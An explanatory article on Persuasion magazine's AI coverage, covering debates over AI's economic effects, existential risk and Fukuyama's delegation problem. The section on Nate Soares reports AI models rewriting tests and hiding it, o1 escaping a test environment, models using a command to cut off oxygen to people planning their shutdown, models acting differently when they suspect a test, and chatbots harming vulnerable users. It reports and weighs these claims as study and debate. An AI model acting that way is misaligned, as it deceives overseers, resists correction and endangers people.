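# Persuasion magazine and its essays and podcasts on artificial intelligence

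## What is Persuasion, and how much does it say about AI?

Persuasion is an American nonprofit online magazine and community that the political scientist Yascha Mounk founded in July 2020. It publishes essays and podcasts on politics, society and culture from a liberal standpoint. "Liberal" here refers to a philosophy of individual freedom, free speech, pluralism and due process, not to the American left. Mounk, who grew up in Germany and teaches at Johns Hopkins University, is its editor-in-chief. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, joined him in 2024 and writes a column for the magazine. Both men, and the people they publish and interview, occasionally discuss artificial intelligence.

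### Origins, aims and critics

Mounk explained why he started the magazine in *The Courage of Our Convictions*, an essay Persuasion published on June 30, 2020. He named the populist right as the main threat to liberal democracy, in Brazil, Poland and India as much as in the United States. He argued that parts of the left, meanwhile, were losing faith in free speech and due process just when opponents of the far right most needed to defend them, and that companies and cultural institutions were firing innocent people "for imaginary offenses." He also blamed the defenders of a free society, who he said too often lacked convincing answers on race and class and belonged to an establishment that people had good reason to rebel against.

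His remedy was a new community of thinkers, activists and citizens, and he invited readers to join if they shared its three aims. The first was a free society in which everyone can pursue "a meaningful life irrespective of who they are." The second was to defend free speech and free inquiry, along with what he called the social practice of persuasion. The third was "to persuade, rather than to mock or troll, those who disagree with us." The essay does not mention technology.

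About a week later, Alex Shephard objected in The New Republic that Persuasion had a very narrow range for a project devoted to free inquiry. "It all comes back to cancel culture," he wrote, referring to the firing or shunning of people over their opinions or supposed offenses. His example was Persuasion's first essay by someone other than Mounk, in which Zaid Jilani proposed ending at-will employment so that employers could not fire people whom online mobs had unjustly targeted. Shephard thought the idea was clever but still a symptom of the fixation. He agreed that the wrongful firings Mounk had written about were concerning, but he doubted that they amounted to a national plague and feared that attention to them would obscure more serious assaults on liberalism while Donald Trump was president.

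This seems a fair description of the first week's output, but it fits the founding essay less well, since Mounk put the populist right first there. Mounk later gave Shephard some support on the question of motive. In *The Gap in Today's Journalism* (2024), a post marking Persuasion's 50,000th subscriber, he wrote that "a big part of the motivation" had been to push back against censoriousness and an unhealthy focus on group identity on his own side of politics. Arguments about speech, identity and populism drew people to the magazine, and they came to AI later, mostly as outsiders.

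### Readers, outlets and paywalls

By Mounk's account in *A Persuasion Milestone!*, the community passed 20,000 members within a few months of its launch. It reached 50,000 subscribers in March 2024 and 100,000 by April 2025. Some of that increase may have come from the merger with Fukuyama's own magazine, which happened between those dates. In July 2026, Mounk and Fukuyama put the figure at 130,000, in 174 countries, in *The Next 250 Years*, a message for the magazine's sixth birthday.

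Most subscribers in these totals receive free emails. Mounk and Fukuyama write that only "a small fraction" pay. SideStack's *Persuasion* page, in a newsletter directory, lists more than 1,000 paying subscribers, at $10 a month or $100 a year, and more than 125,000 free ones. *Persuasion* also receives donations and foundation grants. The John Templeton Foundation supports a series on liberal virtues, and the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations support another on pluralism, according to episode notes reproduced in Play Podcasts' *The Good Fight*, a podcast directory page.

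Several outlets share this staff and readership, so it is easy to credit one with another's work. Persuasion proper is the magazine and community that Mounk runs on the newsletter platform Substack. American Purpose is the magazine that Fukuyama launched in 2020 to track the rise of authoritarianism and rethink liberalism for this century. It has been a section of Persuasion since 2024. According to Persuasion's list of newsletters, the section includes Bookstack, a podcast in which the historian Richard Aldous talks to authors about their new books, and a column on democracy by the political scientist Larry Diamond. Frankly Fukuyama is both a column by Fukuyama, which moved over from American Purpose, and a podcast. Some of the podcast's episodes are short spoken versions of a written column.

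Mounk also writes a weekly column in a newsletter under his own name, on a separate Substack. He expresses his own views there, not the magazine's editorial line. The newsletter also carries his interview podcast, The Good Fight, which Persuasion's team produces. Mounk started the podcast before Persuasion existed, at the think tank New America and the online magazine Slate, and relaunched it in 2020 with *An Exciting Announcement!*, an episode about the founding of Persuasion. A spin-off, The Good Fight Club, brings several guests together to discuss the week's news.

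Mounk doesn't necessarily endorse the guests he interviews, and a friendly question from him is weak evidence of what he believes. On the page that introduces his newsletter, he says he mostly confines himself to questions in these conversations, with more banter in the Club. In March 2026, after Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, broke off an interview, Mounk wrote in the episode notes that he aims to let guests present their ideas in the most compelling way possible and also to question those ideas critically.

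Persuasion now reserves some articles and podcast episodes for paying subscribers, although older descriptions say that only its events and discussions are restricted to members. Many articles and columns remain free, but Mounk put his 2024 post on the gap in journalism behind the paywall, and in mid-November 2026 one of the magazine's five latest issues, a Good Fight episode on religion and democracy, was for paying subscribers. Mounk's newsletter gives paying subscribers full episodes, full transcripts and the essays he does not share with free readers. A paid subscription to either Persuasion or Mounk's newsletter unlocks the whole podcast. How much non-paying readers miss varies. The free preview of *Yascha Answers Your Questions #2* lasts under six minutes and ends well before Mounk discusses what people get wrong about AI.

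### AI in the coverage

A few terms recur in the pieces on AI. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will be destroyed or permanently lose control of its future. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

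These are the main pieces with a known or approximate date. All are episodes of The Good Fight except Mounk's essay, which he published in his own newsletter.

- May 20, 2023: *Will Humanity Survive AI?*, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus
- About 2025: *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an essay by Mounk
- September 30, 2025: *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*, with Bau, a computer scientist
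- November 25, 2025: *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, with Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- December 16, 2025: *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*, with Born, who directs a democracy program at the Packard Foundation
- March 7, 2026: *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, with Ball, a former White House adviser on technology
- March 31, 2026: *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, with Autor, a labor economist (AI is one topic among several)
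- April 4, 2026: *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, with Mallaby, a journalist and biographer of the AI researcher Demis Hassabis
- April 25, 2026: *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, with Garicano, an economist
- December 5, 2026: *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, with Masley, an independent writer on AI

Fukuyama has discussed AI on his own podcast, alone in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* and with the computer security specialist Alex Stamos in *Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI*. On The Good Fight, Mounk asked the philosopher William MacAskill about the danger of AI in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. Mounk's past guests also include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

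Non-paying listeners can hear much of this. The page for *Will Humanity Survive AI?* has an hour of audio and no preview label. The conversations with Soares, Born, Ball, Mallaby and Masley are available only as previews, but these run from 51 minutes for Masley to 86 for Soares.

Mounk thinks the magazine's coverage of AI has been thin. In the essay on AI denialists, which mainly argues that AI matters enormously, he concedes that most articles in Persuasion "don't touch on AI" and that those that do "often get surprisingly little pickup." He explains that he is not a programmer, does not move in technology circles, and finds it hard to work out who the best people to talk to are. The essay dates from about 2025, since Mounk places it a quarter century after the dot-com bubble.

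The podcast has released more episodes about AI since then. The list above has six episodes devoted to AI in the seven months from Bau to Garicano, compared with one in the more than two years before. Part of that increase comes from the podcast releasing more episodes overall. Mounk announced the relaunched Good Fight in 2020 as "bimonthly," and by the spring of 2026 he was releasing about two episodes a week.

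The change is much harder to see as a share of output. Persuasion's episode list for September 30 to October 25, 2025 has twelve episodes, and only the one with Bau is about AI. Mounk released thirty episodes between early February and mid-May 2026. Three were about AI, and a fourth, with Autor, was partly about it. The share is roughly one episode in ten in both periods. The three 2026 episodes about AI came out within seven weeks, in March and April, so shifting the start or end of the count by a month could give a different impression.

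The evidence about the magazine's articles comes from two snapshots. In April 2026, Persuasion's home page showed seven recent posts, one of them about AI, titled *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks*. In mid-November 2026, Reletter, another newsletter directory, listed the five latest issues, none of them about AI. Much of that week's writing was about the midterm elections, which had just taken place, so the week is a poor guide to how often the magazine covers other subjects. Still, neither snapshot gives reason to think Mounk's description of the magazine is out of date.

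His own attention has shifted. His newsletter's introductory page lists the rise of AI first among his column's subjects, and he opened the conversation with Masley in December 2026 by saying he had been "thinking and writing a lot" about it. In their birthday message of July 2026, he and Fukuyama also listed AI, elections and campus life among "the fights that matter." It is unclear whether readers are now more interested in such pieces than when he complained of the lack of pickup.

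## How much do its writers think AI will change?

Mounk and Fukuyama both expect AI to change a great deal. They disagree about how long physical limits, institutions and public resistance can hold it back.

### Mounk against the "denialists"

Mounk makes his case in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, which he published in 2025, probably around the middle of the year. Freddie deBoer's long reply, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, mentions ChatGPT's recent chess loss to a 1970s game console, which made the news in June 2025. The date matters because AI has improved enough since then that claims on both sides have aged badly.

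Mounk compares the present, "at a conservative estimate," to the Industrial Revolution. He thinks AI could end material scarcity, or it could cause mass poverty, war or the end of the human race. He also thinks prestigious newspapers and magazines are underestimating it, like someone in early 19th-century Manchester who treated the steam engine as one interesting development among many. His main example is a New Yorker essay in which Jia Tolentino called AI "gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT.

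Mounk groups the coverage he objects to into three kinds of "AI denialism." The first is the claim that AI is incompetent. He concedes that chatbots make up quotations when they cannot find the real ones, but says they now rival "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields. He lists translation, coding, medical diagnosis and poetry among their skills.

The second kind holds that AI is a "stochastic parrot," a phrase from an influential 2021 paper, meaning that it strings words together based on how often they co-occur in its training data and understands nothing. Mounk accepts that the models work by prediction, but replies that if a machine does in moments what used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change however the machine does it. He also suspects that human intelligence relies heavily on pattern matching.

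Mounk's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov expected it to take a large tactical advantage that he sensed would weaken its position later. It didn't, which shook him because brute calculation had produced a move that felt like human intuition. Deep Blue examined millions of possible continuations. A language model instead predicts which move feels right from the games in its training data, so Mounk argues that it resembles Kasparov more than Deep Blue did.

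Mounk's chess example supports his argument less than he suggests. He says that today's chatbots "vastly outperform Deep Blue," but in 2025 they did not do so at chess, as the loss to the game console shows. The best chess programs of the time combined learned judgment with the kind of search that Deep Blue used. His first reply does not depend on chess and is much stronger.

In the third kind of denial, which is about the economy, people say that the promised productivity gains have not arrived, so AI may be another dot-com bubble. Mounk answers that the internet did transform the economy after the bubble burst, and that the NASDAQ stock index stood four times higher a quarter century later. He also argues that a technology raises productivity only when firms reorganize around it, and that this takes longest when the technology comes from outside an industry. He cites studies in which AI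 matches the most skilled doctors at interpreting test results and diagnosing patients. He says medical practice has barely changed, because regulation is strict and doctors have a strong incentive to avoid being replaced. He expects such barriers to last a surprisingly long time but not forever.

Economists often reassure workers that new technology creates new jobs. Mounk agrees that it always has: scribes disappeared, while marketing professionals and yoga teachers multiplied. But he doubts that the pattern will continue once machines can outdo most people at most tasks, including physical ones. He compares the optimists to Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population described history well up to his own time and then failed. The comparison shows that a long-standing pattern can break, but Mounk's case that this one will depends entirely on his forecast of what machines will be able to do.

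### DeBoer's reply

DeBoer thinks the excitement about AI comes from dissatisfaction with modern life and from people's natural tendency to assume that their own time is the most important because they live in it. He places Mounk in a long line of people who expected history to split in two, from early Christians to the Jacobins. He writes that the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He recalls that very clever people expected the Human Genome Project to transform medicine and were disappointed by the results.

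His test for AI is "Show me." Anyone on a hilltop could see how cars and electric light had changed the landscape, and medicine greatly reduced deaths in childbirth. He says chatbots have done nothing comparable.

The argument about motives gives readers a reason to check Mounk's claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true. A person might equally want to believe that little will change. DeBoer's examples also weaken his appeal to the odds, since cars, electricity and modern medicine did remake ordinary life. He gives the car a quarter century from its arrival as a mass consumer product. The same allowance for AI, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would run until 2047.

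He is more convincing when he complains that Mounk argues by assertion. The essay gives no growth rate or date, and it attributes the missing productivity gains to delay, which could explain almost any disappointing statistic for years to come.

DeBoer did make specific claims, and several have turned out wrong. In a footnote he described a future, which he called plausible but uncertain, in which progress levels off and coding tools can edit programs but not write whole ones. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, from January 2026, Couch described spending much of the workday directing two or three coding agents at once. DeBoer also wrote that language models have no "mental space" in which reasoning could happen. But Mounk explained in an April 2026 episode, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that the better systems now write out an attempt, check it and correct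 it before they answer.

DeBoer's main practical objection was that AI hallucinates, or invents false facts. He argued that even rare hallucinations would rule it out for critical work, because someone would have to check everything, and the checking would cancel out the gains. Mounk told Garicano that many of these problems were now fixed. He had asked the AI model Claude for a paper in political theory, and none of the references he looked up were fake. However, he looked up only some of them, and he was still doing the kind of checking deBoer had described.

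### Fukuyama on the limits of intelligence

Fukuyama's skepticism is different because he doubts AI would bring explosive growth even if superintelligence arrived. His October 2025 column for Persuasion, *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, disputes the prediction that AI will raise growth in rich countries from 2 or 3 percent a year to 10, 15 or even 20 percent. He says he cannot judge whether superintelligence is possible, but he argues that people already have more collective brainpower than ever before and that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds economies back.

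Fukuyama offers three reasons. First, the planet does not have enough land, water and energy for the world's richest economies to keep growing at 10 percent. Second, new products require trial and error with real materials, which no amount of thinking can replace. Third, people have to agree to change. When he heard an engineer from a leading AI firm suggest that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world, he replied that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for one, unionized workers fear for their jobs, business owners don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices and will fight to keep doing so.

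The first reason is the weakest. It assumes that an economy's use of materials grows in step with its income, but much of what AI produces, such as software or a legal contract, takes little material beyond electricity and chips. The second reason holds for anything that has to be built and tested, though better designs could reduce the number of failures. The water example is the most persuasive, since a better plan would not remove any of the opponents Fukuyama lists.

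Fukuyama generalized the point in *What AI Hypists Miss*, a March 2026 essay for Persuasion. According to *The Three Circles of Policy*, an AI-written Orange Pill Wiki page that quotes the essay, he divides policy work into three circles: finding a problem, finding the best solution and carrying it out. "Intelligence only gets you to the end of the second circle," he wrote, adding that a language model cannot deal directly with the people affected, message them or come up with resources. The claim about messages is out of date, because an AI agent with an email account can send them. But the water project lacks city council votes and the authority to raise a tax, and an agent has neither.

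Fukuyama is still not a denialist in Mounk's sense. He accepts that AI will bring "huge productivity gains," citing robotaxis as an example, and he assumes capable machines when he warns that people will delegate too much authority to them. Mounk accepts most of what Fukuyama says about obstacles. He told Garicano that at a meeting in about 2018 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, had pointed out of a hotel window and predicted that robots would be building homes there within three to five years. That didn't happen, and Mounk blamed zoning and permits as well as overpromising. But Mounk thinks the obstacles must eventually give way, while Fukuyama thinks getting anything done will always require people's consent.

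Mounk's favorite comparison, the Industrial Revolution, supports Fukuyama's argument. It took generations to raise most people's living standards, so AI could be just as important and still feel slow to those living through it. The pace will probably also vary by industry. A programmer can adopt a new tool in an afternoon without anyone's approval, while a hospital or a water authority needs the agreement of many people, some of whom stand to lose from the change.

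### Garicano on growth and jobs

Garicano, who teaches at the London School of Economics and used to be a member of the European Parliament, takes a position between the two. He told Mounk that AI is probably as big a revolution as the Industrial Revolution, but for mental rather than physical work. His evidence came from his own research on how politicians talk about climate, for which he had spent six months building a system to collect and classify 46,000 speeches in the European Parliament. He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to redo the whole analysis for speeches about AI, and it finished in six to ten hours. It had his original files to work from, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage.

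He nevertheless rejects Silicon Valley's growth forecasts. He said that economists think in terms of weak links, and that even if AI invented any number of cancer drugs, each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. He added an argument from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago. As goods from the fast-improving part of the economy get cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with food, and the slow part then makes up more of the economy. If one fifth of the economy grows at 20 percent a year and the rest at 1 percent, total growth is 4.8 percent. If the fast part shrinks to one twentieth of the economy, total growth falls to about 2 percent, even though the technology is improving as quickly as before.

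Garicano also warned that economic statistics will miss some of the benefits. When his dishwasher broke, he sent ChatGPT a photo and fixed it himself. He was better off, but GDP was lower than if he had paid a repairer. A Chinese chief executive told him that the company's IT staff now solved problems faster and used the extra time to go home early or play video games. Mounk had made a similar point about farming, which became a small part of the economy because it had made food cheap. If both are right, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI is unimportant, which somewhat weakens the case for the third form of denialism.

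Garicano's evidence on employment conflicted with Mounk's account. Mounk's 2025 essay said that computer programmers, who once earned astonishing wages, had become more likely to be unemployed than recent art history graduates. Garicano said in April 2026 that the statistics showed no big drop in the number of programmers, translators or customer service agents. One study had found some decline among junior workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but he said economists disagree about whether the pandemic contributed to that decline. He thinks forecasters confuse a job with its easiest tasks. By his figure, radiologists spend only 30 percent of their time looking at scans. He develops the idea in *Messy Jobs*, a book with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. According to *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, a Capitalisn't podcast episode about the book, the jobs that survive will be the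 messiest rather than the hardest.

Mounk then asked what would give ordinary people any bargaining power if AI could run farms and law firms and allocate capital. When farming mechanized, the rest of the economy still needed human workers. In his scenario, the remaining jobs would exist because regulations require a human or customers prefer one, and he wondered whether that would be enough to keep workers affluent. This is a better argument than the comparison with Malthus because Mounk identifies what would have to be different this time. It also depends on AI that can do nearly everything, and Mounk admitted the scenario still sounded a little like science fiction.

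In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Mounk and Autor discussed why even generous payments cannot compensate workers for lost dignity.

### Masley on water and electricity

Some people doubt that AI can change much because they think it will run out of natural resources. In the December 2026 episode with Andy Masley, Mounk said that water is often the first thing people raise when he mentions AI. He said some feel guilty about using a chatbot, while others conclude that they needn't worry about lost jobs or dangerous machines because the water will run out first. The second view is close to a fourth form of denialism.

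Masley answered that asking ChatGPT a question that requires a web search uses about as much energy as running a microwave for a second. By his estimate, a person would have to send 200 to 1,000 such prompts a day to raise their carbon emissions by 1 percent, and probably thousands to raise their water use by as much. These estimates look cautious. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* puts one prompt at about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, or 1,500 prompts for 1 percent.

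Mounk overstated the effort when he concluded that reaching 1 percent would mean chatting at a frantic pace in three windows for fifteen hours a day. Over fifteen hours, 1,000 prompts is roughly one a minute and 200 is one every four and a half minutes, which a single window could handle.

Masley complains that people hear large numbers with nothing to compare them to. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes Masley's estimate that American AI data centers used as much water in 2023 as 25,000 Americans do, counting the water used to produce what those people consume. At 422 gallons per person per day, that is over 10 million gallons a day, but only 0.007 percent of the population's use. The share might reach 0.07 percent by 2030. A town with a scarce local supply could still have a problem, but a lack of water is very unlikely to stop AI.

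The electricity figures need more care because they describe chatbots. Masley said that most of AI's energy use now comes from more complicated tasks, particularly those of agents, and gave the example of someone setting forty agents to work on a video game for a day. Skeptical Science calls the chatbot estimates "basically right" but increasingly remote from how people use AI, since an agent calls its model dozens of times to complete one request. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reports that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 of his own prompts to Claude Code over eight weeks, or about 20 a day. At 50 calls per prompt, that would be 1,000 calls a day, the top of Masley's range, and a call that reads through a large program can use far more energy than a short chat.

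Small personal footprints can still add up to a large total. In his conversation with Mounk, Masley accepted that an industry with hundreds of millions or even billions of users will use huge amounts of electricity. He thinks it looks like one industry among many when compared with others.

Masley's comparisons address the guilt of the person typing a prompt, but not the effect of a new data center on a town's electricity bills. The company knows how to build the data center, but residents have to put up with it, and if they object, the project could run into the same trouble as Fukuyama's water system.

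### Testing the forecasts

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. That early figure suggests Mounk was premature when he wrote in 2025 that AI rivaled all but the most gifted humans in most fields, at least if rivaling them means finishing paid work. But the plateau deBoer expected did not follow, and by April 2026 Garicano was describing an explosion of new models over the previous six to eight weeks. The index measures very little of what Fukuyama means by carrying out a solution, because freelance clients have already decided what they want and agreed to pay for it.

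Outside Persuasion, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan hold a view much like Fukuyama's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they classed AI with electricity and the internet, which they considered both "normal" and transformative. They argued that AI's effects would arrive slowly because people and organizations take time to change. Mounk accepts that adoption takes time but expects the delay to end sooner than they do. He expects machines with both physical and mental skills to endanger blue-collar and white-collar jobs together in the "relatively near future," though he has not said how near.

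## Do its writers and guests think AI could destroy humanity?

Several of them think it could, but they disagree about how likely that is and how it would happen. Nate Soares, who appeared on The Good Fight in November 2025, made the most alarming case. He leads an institute that tried for years to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He told Mounk that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

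### Soares's argument

Soares starts from the claim that AI is grown rather than built. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually find the code responsible and rewrite it. Before 2000, for example, many programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900, so programmers fixed the code. A modern AI model has no such lines to fix. Its developers write a program that adjusts trillions of numbers over and over until the model performs well. They understand that program, but not why the resulting numbers produce a machine that can hold a conversation.

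One result is behavior nobody asked for. He told Mounk that users had caught AI models cheating on programming tasks by rewriting the tests to make them easier to pass. Some users reported that a model apologized when they complained, then cheated again and hid the change.

Soares then explains why a machine would pursue anything. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Later they reward it for answers that people like and for chains of reasoning that solve hard problems, and he thinks rewarding such reasoning also rewards persistence. In 2024, OpenAI tested o1, a model trained mostly on math puzzles, by having it steal secret files from several servers. The testers had accidentally left one server off. By Soares's account, o1 found a way out of the test environment, started the server and added a command that sent back the file.

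Soares doesn't claim that o1 felt a desire for the file. He compares it to a chess program, which can't win many games if it keeps losing its queen needlessly. Training a program to win therefore produces one that protects its queen, whether or not it cares about the piece. Soares thinks an AI able to run a company or cure cancer would similarly have to keep going when blocked, gather resources and avoid interruption. It couldn't copy earlier cures for cancer, so it would need general skills for getting past obstacles, including people trying to switch it off. He accepts that developers might train it to make an exception for its operators, but thinks this would be difficult.

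Soares expects AI to develop drives that are related to its training but far from what its developers wanted. Human evolution had a similar result. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but they invented contraception. A taste for sugar and fat helped their ancestors survive, and humans later invented ice cream to satisfy it.

Soares told Mounk that an AI put in charge of a paperclip factory might ignore the paperclips and fill farms with humanlike puppets that interact with it in ways it prefers to the ways real people do. This differs from the well-known thought experiment, discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make paperclips follows its instructions too literally and turns everything into paperclips, including people.

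Finally, Soares argues that such an AI could defeat humanity. Humans went from bare hands to nuclear weapons because intelligence let them make better and better tools. An AI on a computer could earn money online and pay people to do things for it. Soares thinks it would be too late to stop AI once a superintelligence thinks a thousand times faster than people and runs on computers nobody knows about. He thinks people can still shut down AI development before then, but that this gets harder as powerful chips spread around the world.

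### Mounk's objections

Mounk questioned whether the o1 story was so strange, since the testers told o1 to get a file and it did. He compared this to an exercise in Harvard's introductory computer science course, in which students tell teaching assistants how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and the assistants follow every word literally. Soares replied that he told the story to show that o1 was persistent, not that it had a goal nobody had given it. That is reasonable, but it means the story doesn't support his claim about unwanted goals.

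As evidence for that claim, Soares cited chatbots that had harmed vulnerable users. One discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling their parents, and others encouraged people's delusions. Mounk thought the chatbots' training to please users conflicted with their training to obey safety rules, much as a welfare officer may want to help a client but have to follow regulations. Soares answered that the models could explain why such behavior was wrong but did it anyway. He compared their extreme flattery to junk food because it came from training but went further than anyone wanted.

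Mounk's simpler explanation is that a model trained toward two conflicting aims could easily recite a rule and then break it. But this isn't very reassuring, because the developers still failed to get the behavior they wanted.

Mounk also objected to the comparison with evolution. People eat too much ice cream and have fewer children, he said, but humanity is doing well. Soares replied that people depart from evolution's "goal" in ways they are happy with, such as spending time with friends instead of donating to a sperm bank. He thinks many would replace their genes if that gave them bodies that didn't age.

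In this comparison, humans stand for the AI and evolution for its developers, so the developers shouldn't take comfort from the fact that humans are thriving. Mounk could have made the stronger objection that human genes have spread enormously despite contraception, since there are more than eight billion people. Soares has to argue that the real divergence comes later, and human history can't yet confirm that.

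Mounk's best question was whether people could act before AI became superintelligent. Nobody supervised human evolution, but people can watch AI develop and step in. He said that some experts expect AI to improve itself so quickly that people would have only months to react, while others expect a slow process. Soares answered that the speed has little bearing on whether a superintelligence could beat humanity in a fight. That didn't address Mounk's question, because speed matters a great deal to whether people can act in time.

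Soares gave a better answer elsewhere in the conversation when he said that people were already seeing warning signs and carrying on. The signs were also becoming harder to read. In 2024, researchers showed models fake emails about a planned shutdown and gave them a command that would cut off the oxygen of the people responsible. Some models used it. By 2025, he said, models often remarked that the situation looked like a test and didn't use the command. He compared current safety research to a nuclear plant where one team is trying to work out what is happening inside and another is measuring whether it is already exploding.

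The first and last steps of Soares's argument are the easiest to accept: developers don't fully understand their models, and a hidden, hostile superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. The conclusion depends much more on his claims that an AI's drives would be deadly to people and that people wouldn't stop it in time. He supports the claim about deadly drives mostly by analogy.

He told Mounk that there are many ways to lose control and that any one of them would be enough. That makes failure more likely once a dangerous AI exists, but the AI would first have to be dangerous. Suppose a reader gives an 80 percent chance to each of three claims: that a superintelligence would pursue goals of its own, that those goals would be deadly, and that nobody would stop it. The chance that all three are true is then about 51 percent, which is terrifying but well short of the certainty in the book's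 title.

Mounk takes the danger seriously but doesn't share Soares's confidence. His 2025 essay on AI denialists listed human extinction as a possible outcome. He called Soares's argument about the power of intelligence "really compelling," and thought it would become more persuasive once advanced AI controlled household robots. But he asked how anyone could be so certain about something so speculative.

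### Hinton and Marcus on how machines learn

A few weeks earlier, on October 30, 2025, Mounk released *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, explained how a neural network learns, which helps clarify what Soares means by growing an AI.

Hinton's example was a network that learns to recognize birds. It starts with random connections between its artificial neurons. Given a picture of a bird, it might estimate a 55 percent chance that the picture contains one. A method called backpropagation then sends the error back through the network and calculates, for every connection at once, whether to strengthen or weaken it slightly. One adjustment might raise the estimate to 55.001 percent. After a vast number of adjustments, some neurons respond to edges, others to beaks and eyes, and others to whole heads, although nobody specified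 these features.

Language models learn in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the correct answer. Hinton told Mounk that people who call them stochastic parrots imagine they use a table of common phrases, in which "chips" usually follows "fish and." Such a table predicts badly, and he argued that a model has to understand a question to predict its answer well.

Soares made a related point: a nurse can record how a patient responds to epinephrine just by looking, but predicting the nurse's note requires knowledge of what the drug does. Predicting what people write can therefore be harder than writing it, which is a good reason to doubt that training on human text limits a model to human ability.

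Mounk reserved his discussion with Hinton about AI's risks for paying subscribers, but Hinton has explained his worry elsewhere. In The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself a latecomer to the subject. He had recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as people, and said they were much better at sharing knowledge. Copies of a model have the same connections, so developers can transfer what one copy learns to all the others, while people teach each other slowly, mostly through language.

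Hinton also told Mounk that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, but a person lives for only about two billion seconds. The largest language models, he said, have roughly a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. They fit far more experience into far fewer connections, which could make them formidable, though it doesn't show that they would be hostile.

Hinton and Soares disagree about what people can do. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton saw no chance of stopping AI development and said the only hope was to make a benevolent superintelligence. Soares thinks people can stop AI development, and that developers have no idea how to make a superintelligence benevolent.

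Gary Marcus, Mounk's guest on *Will Humanity Survive AI?* in 2023, is a prominent critic of the methods Hinton helped develop. Hinton described Marcus to Mounk as the most vocal supporter of a return to symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. Hinton compared systems that combine the two approaches to a car that uses an electric motor only to inject gasoline into its engine.

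If Marcus is right about the limits of neural networks, people may have more time to prepare, but they are not necessarily safe. Soares also expects language models alone to reach a plateau. But he pointed out to Mounk that training a large model takes as much electricity as a city, while a human runs on about as much as a light bulb. Much more efficient methods must therefore be possible, and nobody knows when someone will find them.

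### Fukuyama and the delegation problem

Fukuyama became worried about AI through his work on how organizations are run. His June 2025 column in Persuasion, *Delegation and Destruction*, is mainly about the danger of AI agents. It begins with harms that had already arrived, such as deepfakes. He said his Instagram feed was full of building collapses that he was sure had never happened.

Fukuyama had been skeptical of this danger before. Later that month, in *Francis Fukuyama on War in the Middle East*, he told Mounk that he had "never really understood" the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, because he assumed someone could always hit a kill switch. He also said he had long avoided talking about AI, so he seems to have doubted the danger without campaigning against the idea. In an earlier interview with Fasting, recorded in *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, he named deepfakes and targeted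 manipulation as AI's two clear challenges to democracy. He didn't mention extinction, but the question was about democratic decline.

His column describes a problem with delegation. Anyone who hands authority to an agent, human or machine, gains its knowledge and speed but gives up some control over what it does. "There is no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control," he wrote in Persuasion.

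In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama told the podcaster Joseph Walker that the idea came from studying the US Army in the late 1990s. The Army had borrowed a German doctrine that generals should set broad aims and leave as much as possible to junior officers, who can see what is happening. Toyota did something similar by giving every assembly-line worker a cord that stopped the whole line. Fukuyama later argued that the right amount of delegation depends on ability, so the economists at the Federal Reserve should have more freedom than airport security screeners.

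That rule would give AI agents more authority as they became more capable. But a capable agent isn't necessarily loyal. Fukuyama told Mounk that nobody programs the most advanced systems in detail, so people don't know whether they can trust the systems they delegate to.

His clearest example is war. He said that Russian and Ukrainian drones were already choosing and destroying targets without human approval. Suppose forty drones each find a target at once, and an officer needs thirty seconds to check each one before approving the strike. The last drone has to wait about twenty minutes, and by then its target may have moved. Letting the drones fire on their own removes the delay, but then the officer can't notice that one target is an ambulance. If the other side has already stopped checking, going back to human approval could mean losing the battle. The army may still have a switch that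 turns off every drone, but using it would put the army at a serious disadvantage.

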